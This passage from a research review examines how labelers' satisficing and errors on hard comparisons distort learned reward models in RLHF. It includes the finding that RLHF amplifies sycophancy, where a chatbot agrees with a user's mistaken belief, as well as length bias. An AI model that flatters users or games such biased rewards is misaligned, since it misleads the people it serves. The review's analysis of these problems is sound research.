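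Active selection also helped with real sushi preferences. Maystre and Grossglauser used data from 5,000 people who each ranked ten kinds of sushi from a set of 100. They turned the rankings into 225,000 comparisons and, whenever a method chose a pair, drew one of the recorded answers at random. All the active methods recovered the overall ranking noticeably faster than random choice, though uncertainty sampling gradually became less effective as it kept choosing from a small set of hard pairs. People's tastes in sushi surely differ, so mixed preferences don't always cancel the benefit of active selection. But ranking ten kinds of sushi is easier than judging long answers, and people didn't consider each pair separately.

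*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) made nearly the comparison needed here, but outside preference learning. It tested four selection rules for training a detector of hate speech on TikTok, with labels from either people or AI models. With either source, all four rules scored within 0.04 of random selection on a measure of performance throughout training. Since the rules brought no reliable gain even with AI labels, there was little benefit for human error to reduce.

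Better labelers help active learners. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that performance on a news dataset fell when the three least accurate of ten labelers replaced the three most accurate. This alone doesn't support the prediction that bad labels hurt active selection more than random choice, since they should hurt both.

Support for the prediction is therefore mixed. Active selection sometimes has no benefit with human labels, but this also happens with simulated and AI labels, and some selection rules work well on human data.

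### Why stored answers are a weak test

The preference results above mostly come from replaying stored answers. The learner selects a pair, and a program looks up the answer someone gave earlier. This lets researchers compare many rules on the same data without collecting new answers.

Replaying stored labels preserves part of the effect of difficulty. If two long contracts confused the person who originally compared them, the stored label is more likely to be wrong. But that person saw the original project's mix of pairs, whereas a live learner could send someone one difficult pair after another. If this makes people tired or bored, they will make mistakes that aren't in the stored data.

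Replay can also make active selection look worse than it is. Gleave and Irving point out that a learner limited to existing summaries can't create new pairs that might be more informative.

Test scores can also mislead, because the test labels usually come from the same source as the training labels. Suppose labelers choose the longer response whenever a comparison is hard. A reward model trained on many hard pairs will learn this shortcut quickly, and its test score will rise because the test labels contain the same shortcut. Active selection would then seem to help, even though it taught the reward model the wrong thing.

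Zhao and Jun partly guarded against this with a second test. Their reward model chose the best of eight chatbot answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other AI reward models scored its choices. Their rule did better than all five alternatives, although some differences were within the margin of error. Adding this test is better than relying on the human test labels alone, but AI judges can also favor long answers, as people do.

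A count of labels also leaves out how long they take. If an active learner needs 67 labels where random choice needs 100, it saves a third of the labels. But if its comparisons take twice as long to read, it uses 34% more of the labelers' time. A labeler in a hurry might avoid the extra reading by satisficing, which wouldn't be visible in the stored label.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would have the same people answer pairs selected at random and pairs selected by one or more rules, without knowing which were which. Simulated labelers would answer under the same conditions. Researchers would then train reward models on each set of answers and compare the models' accuracy.

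The simulated labelers should make as many mistakes on random pairs as people do. Otherwise, people might benefit less from active selection because they make more mistakes on all pairs. Maystre and Grossglauser found in simulations that adaptive selection helps more when answers are less noisy. Suppose the error rates match and random pairs produce a reward model that is 80% accurate with either group. If choosing pairs by information gain raises accuracy to 86% with simulated labelers but only 82% with people, then people's difficulty with the selected pairs has eliminated four of the six points of improvement.

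The researchers would also need a trusted answer for every pair. For robot clips, this could come from the true reward, as long as the labelers know exactly what earns reward. For rental contracts, the researchers could write two versions that differ only in who pays for roof repairs. For matters of taste, the best standard is probably the labeler's own answer after a long, paid second look.

Researchers should decide which pairs are hard before anyone answers, and choose hard and easy pairs with similar reward gaps. They should also show some pairs to the same person twice, to help distinguish guessing from stable differences in taste.

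Finally, the order of the questions should vary. Some labelers would get a shuffled mix of pairs, while others would get long runs from a single selection rule, with the learner updating its choices as they answer. If people make more mistakes on the same kinds of pairs in the long runs than in the shuffled mix, active selection is tiring them, an effect that replay would miss.

To detect a drop in labelers' accuracy from 80% on easy pairs to 75% on hard ones, the experiment would need about 1,100 answers of each type, or somewhat more because answers from the same person aren't independent. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, so 1,100 comparisons would take little more than an hour. Comparing 1,100 pairs of rental contracts would take 1,100 hours if each pair took an hour.

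## What does difficulty-linked error do to the learned reward?

Without that experiment, nobody can say how many extra mistakes people make on the comparisons a learner selects. But the formulas already show that the number of mistakes would affect a reward model less than whether those mistakes favor one kind of answer.

There are three patterns to consider:

- Uniform error, where labelers toss a coin on the same share of all comparisons.
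- Difficulty-linked error, where they toss a coin more often on hard comparisons.
- One-sided shortcuts, where they fall back on a rule that favors one kind of answer, such as the longer one.

### Coin tosses shrink the scale

Suppose labelers answer a fifth of all comparisons by coin toss and the rest carefully, with a β of 1. They still choose the better option more than half the time on every pair, so a reward model with enough labels can rank every pair correctly. But it will underestimate the differences in reward, especially the large ones.

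| True gap | How often the better option wins | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 86% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 89% | 2.14 |

Coin tosses again limit the gap the model can learn, here to about 2.2. This does no harm if engineers use the model only to pick the best of several answers, because that depends only on how the model ranks them. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, because engineers balance them against a penalty for drifting too far from the original system. They can partly offset smaller scores by reducing the penalty.

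*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a model can recover most of the true order if labelers' accuracy rises with the gap and never falls below 50%. The proof assumes that the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels, which is a strong assumption for real data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites projects where people agreed on only 73% to 76% of comparisons.

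Shen and colleagues also reversed labels at random in four public preference datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Reversing 30% of labels is equivalent to tossing a coin on 60% of comparisons, because a coin toss matches the careful answer half the time. As the errors increased, the models' predictions moved toward 50% but mostly didn't reverse.

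### Errors on hard pairs distort the weights

If labelers guess at random mainly on near-identical pairs, the reward model underestimates some gaps that were already small, which matters little. Guessing does more damage when a pair is hard because it takes a lot of work to evaluate. The reward model then undervalues whatever takes work to judge.

Suppose an accurate answer is worth 2 units more than an inaccurate one, and a polite answer 1 unit more than a rude one. Labelers can see politeness at a glance, so they choose the polite answer 73% of the time, as the formula predicts. Checking accuracy takes work, so they guess at random on half of those pairs and choose the accurate answer 69% of the time instead of 88%. The reward model learns a gap of 1 for politeness but only 0.8 for accuracy. It will then score a polite, wrong answer above a rude, correct one, even though the guesses weren't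 biased toward politeness.

Asking about that trade-off directly helps. Suppose a third of the training pairs set a correct, rude answer against a polite, wrong one, and labelers answer half of these at random too. The weights that best fit all the labels are then about 1.04 for accuracy and 0.77 for politeness. Accuracy again has the larger weight, but it counts for only about a third more than politeness, when it should count for twice as much.

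In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested difficulty-linked errors on simulated robots. They put wrong labels on pairs at random, mostly on pairs of similar movements, or on the pairs to which the reward model gave the closest scores. The table shows how much reward the robots earned when 30% of the labels were wrong.

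| Where the wrong labels fell | Two-legged robot, walking | "Cheetah" robot, running | Four-legged robot, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Closest predicted scores | 498 | 182 | 195 |

Errors on hard pairs did more harm than uniform errors in two of the three tasks and less in the third. Each figure is an average of five runs, which varied widely, with standard deviations of about 80 to 230. The learner's filter for suspicious labels was designed for uniform errors, so some of the harm may come from the filter missing other kinds of error. Li and colleagues also reversed every label on the pairs with the closest scores, whereas a labeler who tosses a coin gets half of them right.

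In another of their tests, errors concentrated on similar pairs did much less harm than random errors. A small AI model compared images of a pole that a program was learning to balance, and got 46% of the comparisons wrong, mostly where the images looked alike. The program still learned the task reasonably well, scoring −201. When the same share of errors was spread at random, it failed completely, scoring −2,237.

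### One-sided shortcuts become part of the reward

When two answers are equally good, a shortcut that favors length earns the longer one an undeserved bonus, as an earlier example showed. If labelers take the shortcut on 40% of such pairs and it picks the longer answer 90% of the time, that answer's share of the labels is:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

With β set to 1, that share corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.66/0.34), which is also about 0.66 units. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.)

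The bonus can spread to other pairs because the reward model scores each answer separately. A long answer that is really half a unit worse than a short one could outscore it. Pairs that labelers judge carefully would reduce the bonus, so its size depends on how much of the training data they answered by shortcut. If they take shortcuts mainly on close calls, selecting more close calls for labeling will make the bonus larger.

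Hiring more labelers makes this worse if engineers keep only the majority's choice, because voting strengthens whichever way the labels already lean. With five independent labelers, the longer answer wins the vote 78% of the time, and the bonus grows to about 1.27. Voting does help with coin tosses, where the labels still lean toward the better option. In the earlier example with a true gap of 1, a vote of five would raise that option's share from 68% to 82%. If engineers instead train on all five labels separately, the bonus stays at 0.66, but the extra data makes it look more certain.

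Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each pair of replies, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, they convert the probability p that labelers choose the agreeing reply into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model favors agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds are above zero.

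This means a few clear-cut pairs can outweigh many slightly biased ones. Suppose the reply that agrees with the user wins 60% of the time on nine pairs but only 1% of the time on a tenth, which is easy because the user's mistake is obvious. The average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model favors correcting the user. If labelers answer the tenth pair at random a fifth of the time, the average rises to +0.15 and the model favors agreement.

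Training then amplifies the bias. In the idealized version that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the odds of each output by e^(k × reward), where k measures how strongly training optimizes for reward. If a chatbot initially gives long and short answers equally often, and both are equally good, a reward bonus of 0.66 for long answers raises their share to 66% when k is 1, 88% when k is 3, and 96% when k is 5.

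Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

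There is similar evidence for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which the labels slightly favored longer answers and RLHF greatly amplified that preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines reward models' training data for the source of their preferences for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and concludes that standard RLHF magnifies subtle patterns in that data.

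None of this shows that satisficing caused the original bias. A labeler might also choose an agreeing reply because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake, and the reward model would learn the same preference in each case.

### When is satisficing just a lower β?

One kind of satisficing fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models a person whose choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, so the paper uses the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random, to avoid assuming anything else about the person. With two options, the resulting formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, and a larger shortfall ε means a lower rationality parameter β.

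The proof is simple for two options that differ by Δ. A person who picks the better option with probability p loses Δ the rest of the time, so the average shortfall is (1 − p)Δ. Setting this equal to ε gives p = 1 − ε/Δ. If Δ is 1 and ε is 0.27, then p is 73%, which corresponds to a β of 1. If ε is 0.5 instead, the person chooses at random and β is 0.

But ε and β can't both stay the same from pair to pair. When the gap is 1, a labeler with an ε of 0.2 picks the better option 80% of the time, which gives a β of 1.39. When the gap is 10, a labeler with the same ε picks it 98% of the time, which gives a β of 0.39. The proof therefore doesn't justify using one β for every comparison.

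It also doesn't cover the shortcuts that survey researchers study, because those follow a pattern. Someone who favors the longer answer, or the first one, chooses less randomly than their average reward allows. When two answers are equally good, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split whatever β is, so it can't produce a 66% share for the longer one.

Treating a biased person as merely noisy can seriously harm reward learning. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, in small artificial worlds with 64 possible reward functions. A learner tried to infer each person's reward function from their actions. When it wrongly assumed that the person's mistakes were random, it could do worse than if it had learned nothing and kept treating all 64 functions as equally likely.

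In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't notice a larger one farther away. The learner wrongly infers that they don't much want the larger one. Similarly, if labelers never notice a subtle error in a fluent answer, a reward model may wrongly learn that they don't mind such errors.

Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its exact strength did much better than one that treated mistakes as random. Some biased simulated people even revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational ones, because their behavior varied more with those goals. This advantage is unlikely to apply to labelers' shortcuts. Someone who picks the longer answer without reading will pick it whatever they want, so the choice reveals nothing about their preferences. The simulated people were also acting to achieve their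 goals, whereas labelers compare two options.

Theory doesn't settle how accurate a model of the labeler needs to be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that someone could design a tiny bias that causes an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at worst proportional to the error in the labeler model.

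### Why agreement can miss the problem

Shared shortcuts can increase agreement between labelers, which engineers often treat as a sign of quality. Satisficing can likewise make a questionnaire look more reliable. When two answers are equally good, careful labelers who choose independently agree half the time. At the shortcut rate in the length example, agreement rises to 55%, and it would reach 82% if labelers always took the shortcut.

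In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) found that agreement was a poor guide in practice. They trained a simulated robot to stand, walk or run over ten rounds of feedback. In each round, they chose pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's answer became the label. For comparison, they trained robots on labels from a program that had access to the true reward.

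In the first round, people hardly agreed (about 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet their labels produced better robots than the program's did. Agreement had risen to 0.45 by the last round, but the robots trained on human labels then did worse than those trained on the program's labels. When standing, they earned 61% as much reward as robots trained directly on the true reward, compared with 96% for the program's labels. The difference was smaller for walking (80% and 91%) and running (53% and 60%).

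Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide the robot well once its movements were close to the target. This is consistent with people doing worse on hard pairs, but there are other explanations. Feedback stopped after 190,000 steps and training continued to 500,000, so the robots had time to exploit flaws in the learned reward. People may also have understood the task differently from how the program defined it, since the robot they taught to "walk" ended up running.

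They then tested whether training only on labels with high agreement would help. They trained reward models on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. The table shows the robots' reward relative to that of robots trained on the true reward.

| Task | Highest agreement | Random | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
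| Walking | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Running | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

High-agreement labels did no better than random ones overall, and much worse for walking. One might expect them to do best if low-quality labels were a serious problem, so this is some evidence against worrying about noisy labels. But low-agreement labels produced the worst robots in every task. The pairs everyone agrees on are probably easy ones that give the reward model little information, so filtering for agreement removes useful questions along with bad answers. The high and low groups also shared about 27 pairs, which would make the difference between them look smaller.

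### Why accuracy can miss it

Engineers also commonly check how well the reward model predicts labels held out of training. Coin tosses barely affect this measure, because it counts only which answer scores higher, not by how much. One-sided shortcuts can even improve it, since the held-out labels contain them too. When two answers are equally good, a reward model with the length bonus will match 66% of those labels, while an unbiased model will match only half.

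Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how wrong labels affect a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Yet reversing 10% of labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% reduced it by 4.5.

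Satisficing labelers would have to answer at random on about 33% of comparisons to halve the gap for the smaller model, and on about 65% for the larger one. These errors would be in addition to any already in the dataset. Commercial reward models are usually larger than both and may tolerate more error, although Wu cautions that the damage might also be harder to detect in them.

Random errors skewed the learned reward too. Reversing 30% of the original labels at random raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. Length is easy for a model to detect, so the model may still learn it when errors obscure subtler signs of quality. If so, random guesses could strengthen a preference for length even when no labeler uses length as a shortcut.

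Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were reversed, the reward model trained on the original labels scored their picks no higher than random choices. But the damaged models' own scores rose steadily with the number of answers, so an engineer watching only those scores would think the system was improving.

### Does it matter which labels are wrong?

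In Wu's most relevant experiment for active learning, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging than errors on clear ones.

That is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model. If careful labelers split 52 to 48 on a close pair, reversing their labels gives 48 to 52, which should hardly matter. *RLTHF* (2025) found nearly the opposite on the same dataset. The researchers trained a reward model on all the labels and reversed the 25% that it disagreed with. Chatbots trained on the changed labels did better, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

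The two experiments may have reversed quite different labels, so they don't directly contradict each other. Wu's experiment is also harsher than real satisficing, because labelers who guess at random get half of the hard pairs right. But *RLTHF* gives another reason to worry about hard pairs. Its method saves money by sending people mainly the pairs that an AI labels least reliably. The wrong human labels were mixed in with those pairs, so the method was more likely to pick them up and carry them into later rounds.

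### Would labelers notice a wrong label?

Wu also ran a choice-blindness experiment to test whether people would notice if their recorded choice was wrong. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, they saw a new page with the answer they had supposedly selected and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. They did not object to 91% of these swaps.

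In one case, a worker chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The swaps came after people had chosen, so the 91% figure measures what people notice, not how carefully they compare or how often they make errors. In about a third of the swaps, people didn't object but gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they evidently remembered something about it. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, and 36% were too vague to match to either. Some people may also have trusted the page over their own memory.

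Wu found that AI judges were more likely to accept a swap when their first preference was weak, but didn't report the same comparison for people, so the experiment doesn't show that people miss more swaps on hard pairs. It does suggest that asking labelers to explain a choice is a weak safeguard.

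## Does it help to make the comparisons easier?

When people answer carelessly, survey designers usually start by making the question easier. Krosnick's formula predicts that this will reduce satisficing, especially among people with little ability or motivation. Survey researchers have run randomized experiments on question wording, format, length and order, but they have tried only a few of these changes on labelers.

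### Wording

Many questionnaires ask people how far they agree with a statement such as "My overall health is excellent". An item-specific question asks them to rate their health on a scale from excellent to very bad. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) argues that the agree-disagree version adds a step, because people have to judge their health and then translate that judgment into a level of agreement. The answers are also ambiguous. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, or may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak.

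Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, each covering 10 to 23 countries. People answered the same questions in different formats about an hour apart. This let the researchers estimate each format's quality, meaning the share of variation in answers that reflects people's opinions rather than random error or habits in using the scale.

For questions about how many immigrants to admit, quality averaged 0.87 with item-specific options and 0.50 with agree-disagree options. Timing explains part of the gap, because the agree-disagree versions appeared in a later questionnaire, and the item-specific questions scored only 0.76 when people answered them again there. Adding options to the agree-disagree scale didn't help. For questions about the effects of immigration, quality fell from 0.45 with five options to 0.27 with eleven.

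Item-specific wording did not help with a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. The item-specific version had a quality of 0.21, compared with 0.20 and 0.48 for two agree-disagree versions. Saris and colleagues suspect that people don't know what doctors keep from them. Better wording would also do little to help a labeler who can't tell whether a legal argument is sound.

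Nobody seems to have compared these two formats on labelers. "Which answer is better?" already works like an item-specific question, so labeling projects probably have less to gain. Their instructions may still be hard to follow. Eckman and colleagues recommend writing at an eighth-grade reading level and putting definitions in the question itself, because people often ignore links to them. In 2024, they knew of no research on whether this improves labels.

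The closest labeling test is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which changed what people were asked to judge. The researchers showed people clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. One clip can be better because the vehicle scored more points, or because it made better decisions. Reward-learning methods assume that people judge by one standard or the other, so the researchers tried to steer people toward each.

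Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some standards in some settings. Training people to apply a standard worked more consistently, but in a follow-up experiment people failed to carry one of the standards over to a new task, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. So wording can change which standard labelers apply, but whether simpler wording would make them take fewer shortcuts is still untested.

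### Splitting a question into parts

Web surveys often give people a list and ask them to tick everything that applies. A forced-choice version asks for a yes or no on each item. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) compared the two formats 16 times in surveys of university students. Students selected 5.0 items on average with forced choice and 4.1 with tick-all lists.

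The extra answers seem to come from more thought. Students who answered the tick-all lists quickly chose 3.7 items, while slower ones chose 5.6. With forced choice, speed hardly mattered (5.0 and 5.2 items). On the tick-all lists, the quick students also favored items near the top in eight of the ten questions Smyth and colleagues checked for this, while the slower students did so in one. Ticking more boxes takes longer, which could explain some of the difference in the number of items chosen, but not why the quick students favored the top of the list.

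A habit of saying yes could also produce more selections. To check, Smyth and colleagues added a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of the forced-choice questions, but this didn't reduce the number of yes answers. Pew Research Center (2019) gives another reason to trust the higher counts, at least for undesirable experiences that are fairly common. People are more likely to hide something like addiction treatment than to invent it.

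Forced choice makes each decision simpler, but students spent about two and a half times as long on it. Forced choice probably works by making items harder to skip.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on labelers in the tweet-labeling experiment reported in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of the task, collected labels for the same 3,000 tweets in each version, and trained language models on those labels. The accuracy figures below are the average of the models' accuracy on tweets with the label and their accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

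| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
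| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

As in the surveys, people ticked the fewest labels when both were on one screen. Separate questions produced better models of offensive language, but their benefit for hate speech is doubtful. On hate speech, the model trained on one-screen labels came fourth on accuracy but first on a measure of how well the models ranked tweets from least to most hateful, and the differences were small on both measures. Nobody knows the true labels, so the extra labels from separate questions could be mistakes.

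A labeling team could split an overall preference in a similar way, by asking which answer is more accurate and which is easier to follow. Kern and colleagues didn't test splitting a single judgment, because their two labels were separate judgments from the start. No experiment seems to have tested it on preference comparisons.

Splitting the overall question into one question per quality should make trade-off pairs much easier to judge. A labeler who struggles to choose between a thorough answer and a readable one may have no trouble saying which is more thorough and which is more readable. But those two judgments don't show which quality matters more to the labeler, which is the main thing a trade-off pair can reveal. Engineers would have to set the weights themselves or keep the overall question as well. Asking it last might remind labelers to consider both qualities, but it could also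 lead them to give weight to a quality they don't care about.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

Another way to simplify a comparison is to show one answer at a time and ask for a score. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset. Their 33 labelers, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged the same material in both formats at different times. They rated single answers from 1 to 5. In comparisons, they either chose the better answer and said whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither. Two people judged each pair.

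Neither format produced clearly better agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. The preference implied by a person's ratings exactly matched their direct choice only 60% of the time, although most mismatches involved a tie in one format rather than a reversal.

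Labelers also disagreed about different items in the two formats. An item counted as ambiguous if the two labelers' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the two sets were identical. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item.

That conclusion is probably too strong. With two labelers per item, a single careless answer can make an item look ambiguous, so the overlap might be low even if the same format were repeated, which the researchers didn't test. The overlap is still higher than the roughly 0.11 to 0.15 expected by chance, so some items do seem to be hard in both formats.

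Ratings don't reduce the work much, because someone still has to read both answers. They are also less useful for close calls, since two answers that both deserve a 4 will tie even if one is slightly better. The experiment gives little reason to expect that replacing comparisons with ratings would reduce satisficing, though it measured agreement, not effort or accuracy.

### Shorter sessions and shuffled order

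In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) randomized the order of question blocks in a web survey, so each topic came early for some people and late for others. Answers given later in the survey were faster, shorter and more uniform. Practice could explain the speed, but the shorter, more uniform answers look more like satisficing.

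But cutting a survey's length doesn't always help. In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) invited 4,000 Austrian households to take a survey described as lasting either 35 or 50 minutes. The shorter version got slightly more responses (38% compared with 34%), but the answers were no better. People skipped about three questions in each version, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values near the end varied just as much in both.

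These results are compatible. Both Austrian versions took about ten minutes longer than announced, so people may have been tired by the end of either one. In the Gallup surveys, order effects didn't increase over the first twenty or so questions, which also suggests that only quite short sessions avoid fatigue. If labelers are similar, cutting a session from 300 comparisons to 200 might not help much.

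No experiment seems to have compared batch lengths for labelers, but the tweet experiment offers a hint. Some people in it judged up to 50 tweets for one label and then the same tweets for the other. They called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that task came first and 54.4% when it came second. Models were also worse at predicting the offensive-language labels collected in the second task. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason, but they saw no similar drop in the models' performance for hate speech. Judging the tweets for hate speech first may also have changed what people counted as merely offensive.

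Shuffling the items keeps any one of them from always coming last. It spreads the effects of fatigue and of comparing each item with the previous one across the items but, as Eckman and colleagues note, doesn't prevent either. An active learner has to choose the order, so it could shuffle only within each batch of comparisons. It could also mix in some easy pairs, but labelers would still be more tired in later batches.

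Randomizing which answer appears first has a similar limit. Suppose careful labelers would choose the better answer 73% of the time, but on a fifth of comparisons they take the first answer they see. The better answer wins 58% of the time if it always comes second and 78% if it always comes first. With random positions it wins 68%, the same as if labelers tossed a coin on that fifth. Randomization turns the bias toward the first answer into random error, which does less harm to the learned reward. It doesn't reduce a preference for length, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

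### Telling labelers what to look at

A learner can tell people which part of a question matters instead of changing the question's form. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, tests this on a robot arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee. The robot should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person.

The robot first watches demonstrations. People can't attend to everything at once, so they may show clearly how to treat the laptop but neglect the distance to the person. An existing method sorts the features into those that were taught well, those that were neglected, and those that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. It uses patterns in the demonstrations to detect neglected features and a language model to identify irrelevant ones.

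Merker and colleagues use this diagnosis in two ways:

- They correct the robot's starting beliefs. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the person, and assumes that the apple hardly matters. Selecting comparisons by information gain then favors pairs that differ in their distance from the person.
- They add an explanation to each comparison. It names the feature the robot is uncertain about and asks people to focus on it.

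In simulation, they tested the method in two scenes, with 20 combinations of neglected features. They scored each method by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest. Compared with standard active learning, correcting the starting beliefs improved this score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. These gains came without explanations, and the simulated labelers didn't satisfice, so the gains reflect more useful questions rather than more careful answers.

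In a test with a real robot arm carrying a knife, the standard method moved the knife noticeably closer to a cat when the demonstrations had not accounted for the cat, while the corrected method kept the knife away from it.

In a user study that followed, twelve people each tried all four combinations of ordinary or corrected starting beliefs, with or without explanations. In each combination, they answered ten comparisons for a robot that had learned too little about the laptop and ten for one that had learned too little about the person, for a total of 80 comparisons per participant. The order of the combinations varied between participants.

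Correcting the beliefs and adding explanations each led the robot to learn a significantly better reward. The two helped about equally, and using both helped most. But only the explanations made the task feel easier. The table gives the participants' ratings of their workload, where lower is easier, and their average ranking of the four versions, where 1 is best.

| Version | Workload (0–100) | Average rank |
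|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beliefs, no explanation | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected beliefs, no explanation | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary beliefs, with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected beliefs, with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

With an explanation, participants also found it easier to choose and better understood what each question was for. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant.

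This is the best evidence that making comparisons easier can improve a learned reward, because the researchers randomized the order of the versions and knew the true reward. The effects on the reward were large enough to be clear with only 12 people. But the researchers told participants the four goals in advance, so nobody had to work out their own preferences. They also told the system exactly what the demonstrations had neglected, whereas a real system would sometimes direct people's attention to the wrong feature.

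The study also didn't measure shortcuts, so explanations could have helped by reducing them or by making clear which of the four goals to apply. Some of the benefit may also come from a more accurate model of the labeler, because the method treats an explained answer as evidence about the named feature alone.

### When an explanation changes the answer

An explanation may make a comparison easier by removing the trade-off. One participant in the robot study wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked doing the balancing themselves.

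In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance then declined as the robot asked more questions. The answers showed that the robot should stay away from the person, but not how to balance that against staying away from the laptop. When Merker and colleagues added explanations to the standard method, it ended up performing worse than it did without them. They suggest broadening the explanation as the robot learns, but haven't tested when or how to do so.

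The same could happen with chatbots. Suppose a labeler would prefer a readable answer with one small mistake to a dense but flawless one. If the instructions are to focus on accuracy, the labeler will choose the dense answer. That choice is correct as a judgment of accuracy, but if the reward model is trained on it as an overall preference, the interface has caused a feedback error.

Suggested answers and examples can steer people too. Eckman and colleagues describe research in which labelers worked faster when they only had to check a suggested label, but sometimes failed to correct wrong ones. Labelers can also rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions. Pointing out a feature without saying which option is better should be less risky, but it still tells people what to care about.

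### Which kind of difficulty to remove

A learner loses almost no information by dropping near-identical pairs, and selecting pairs by information gain already avoids them. Dropping trade-off pairs loses much more. In the earlier example with accuracy and brevity, a trade-off pair that labelers answer by coin toss half the time still provides slightly more information than a carefully answered clear pair (0.27 units compared with 0.21), if the learner accounts for the coin tosses. A design that reduced the coin tosses to a fifth of answers would raise the 0.27 to 0.69. Helping people answer trade-off pairs therefore yields far more information than replacing those pairs with clear ones, provided that the help doesn't make the choice for them.

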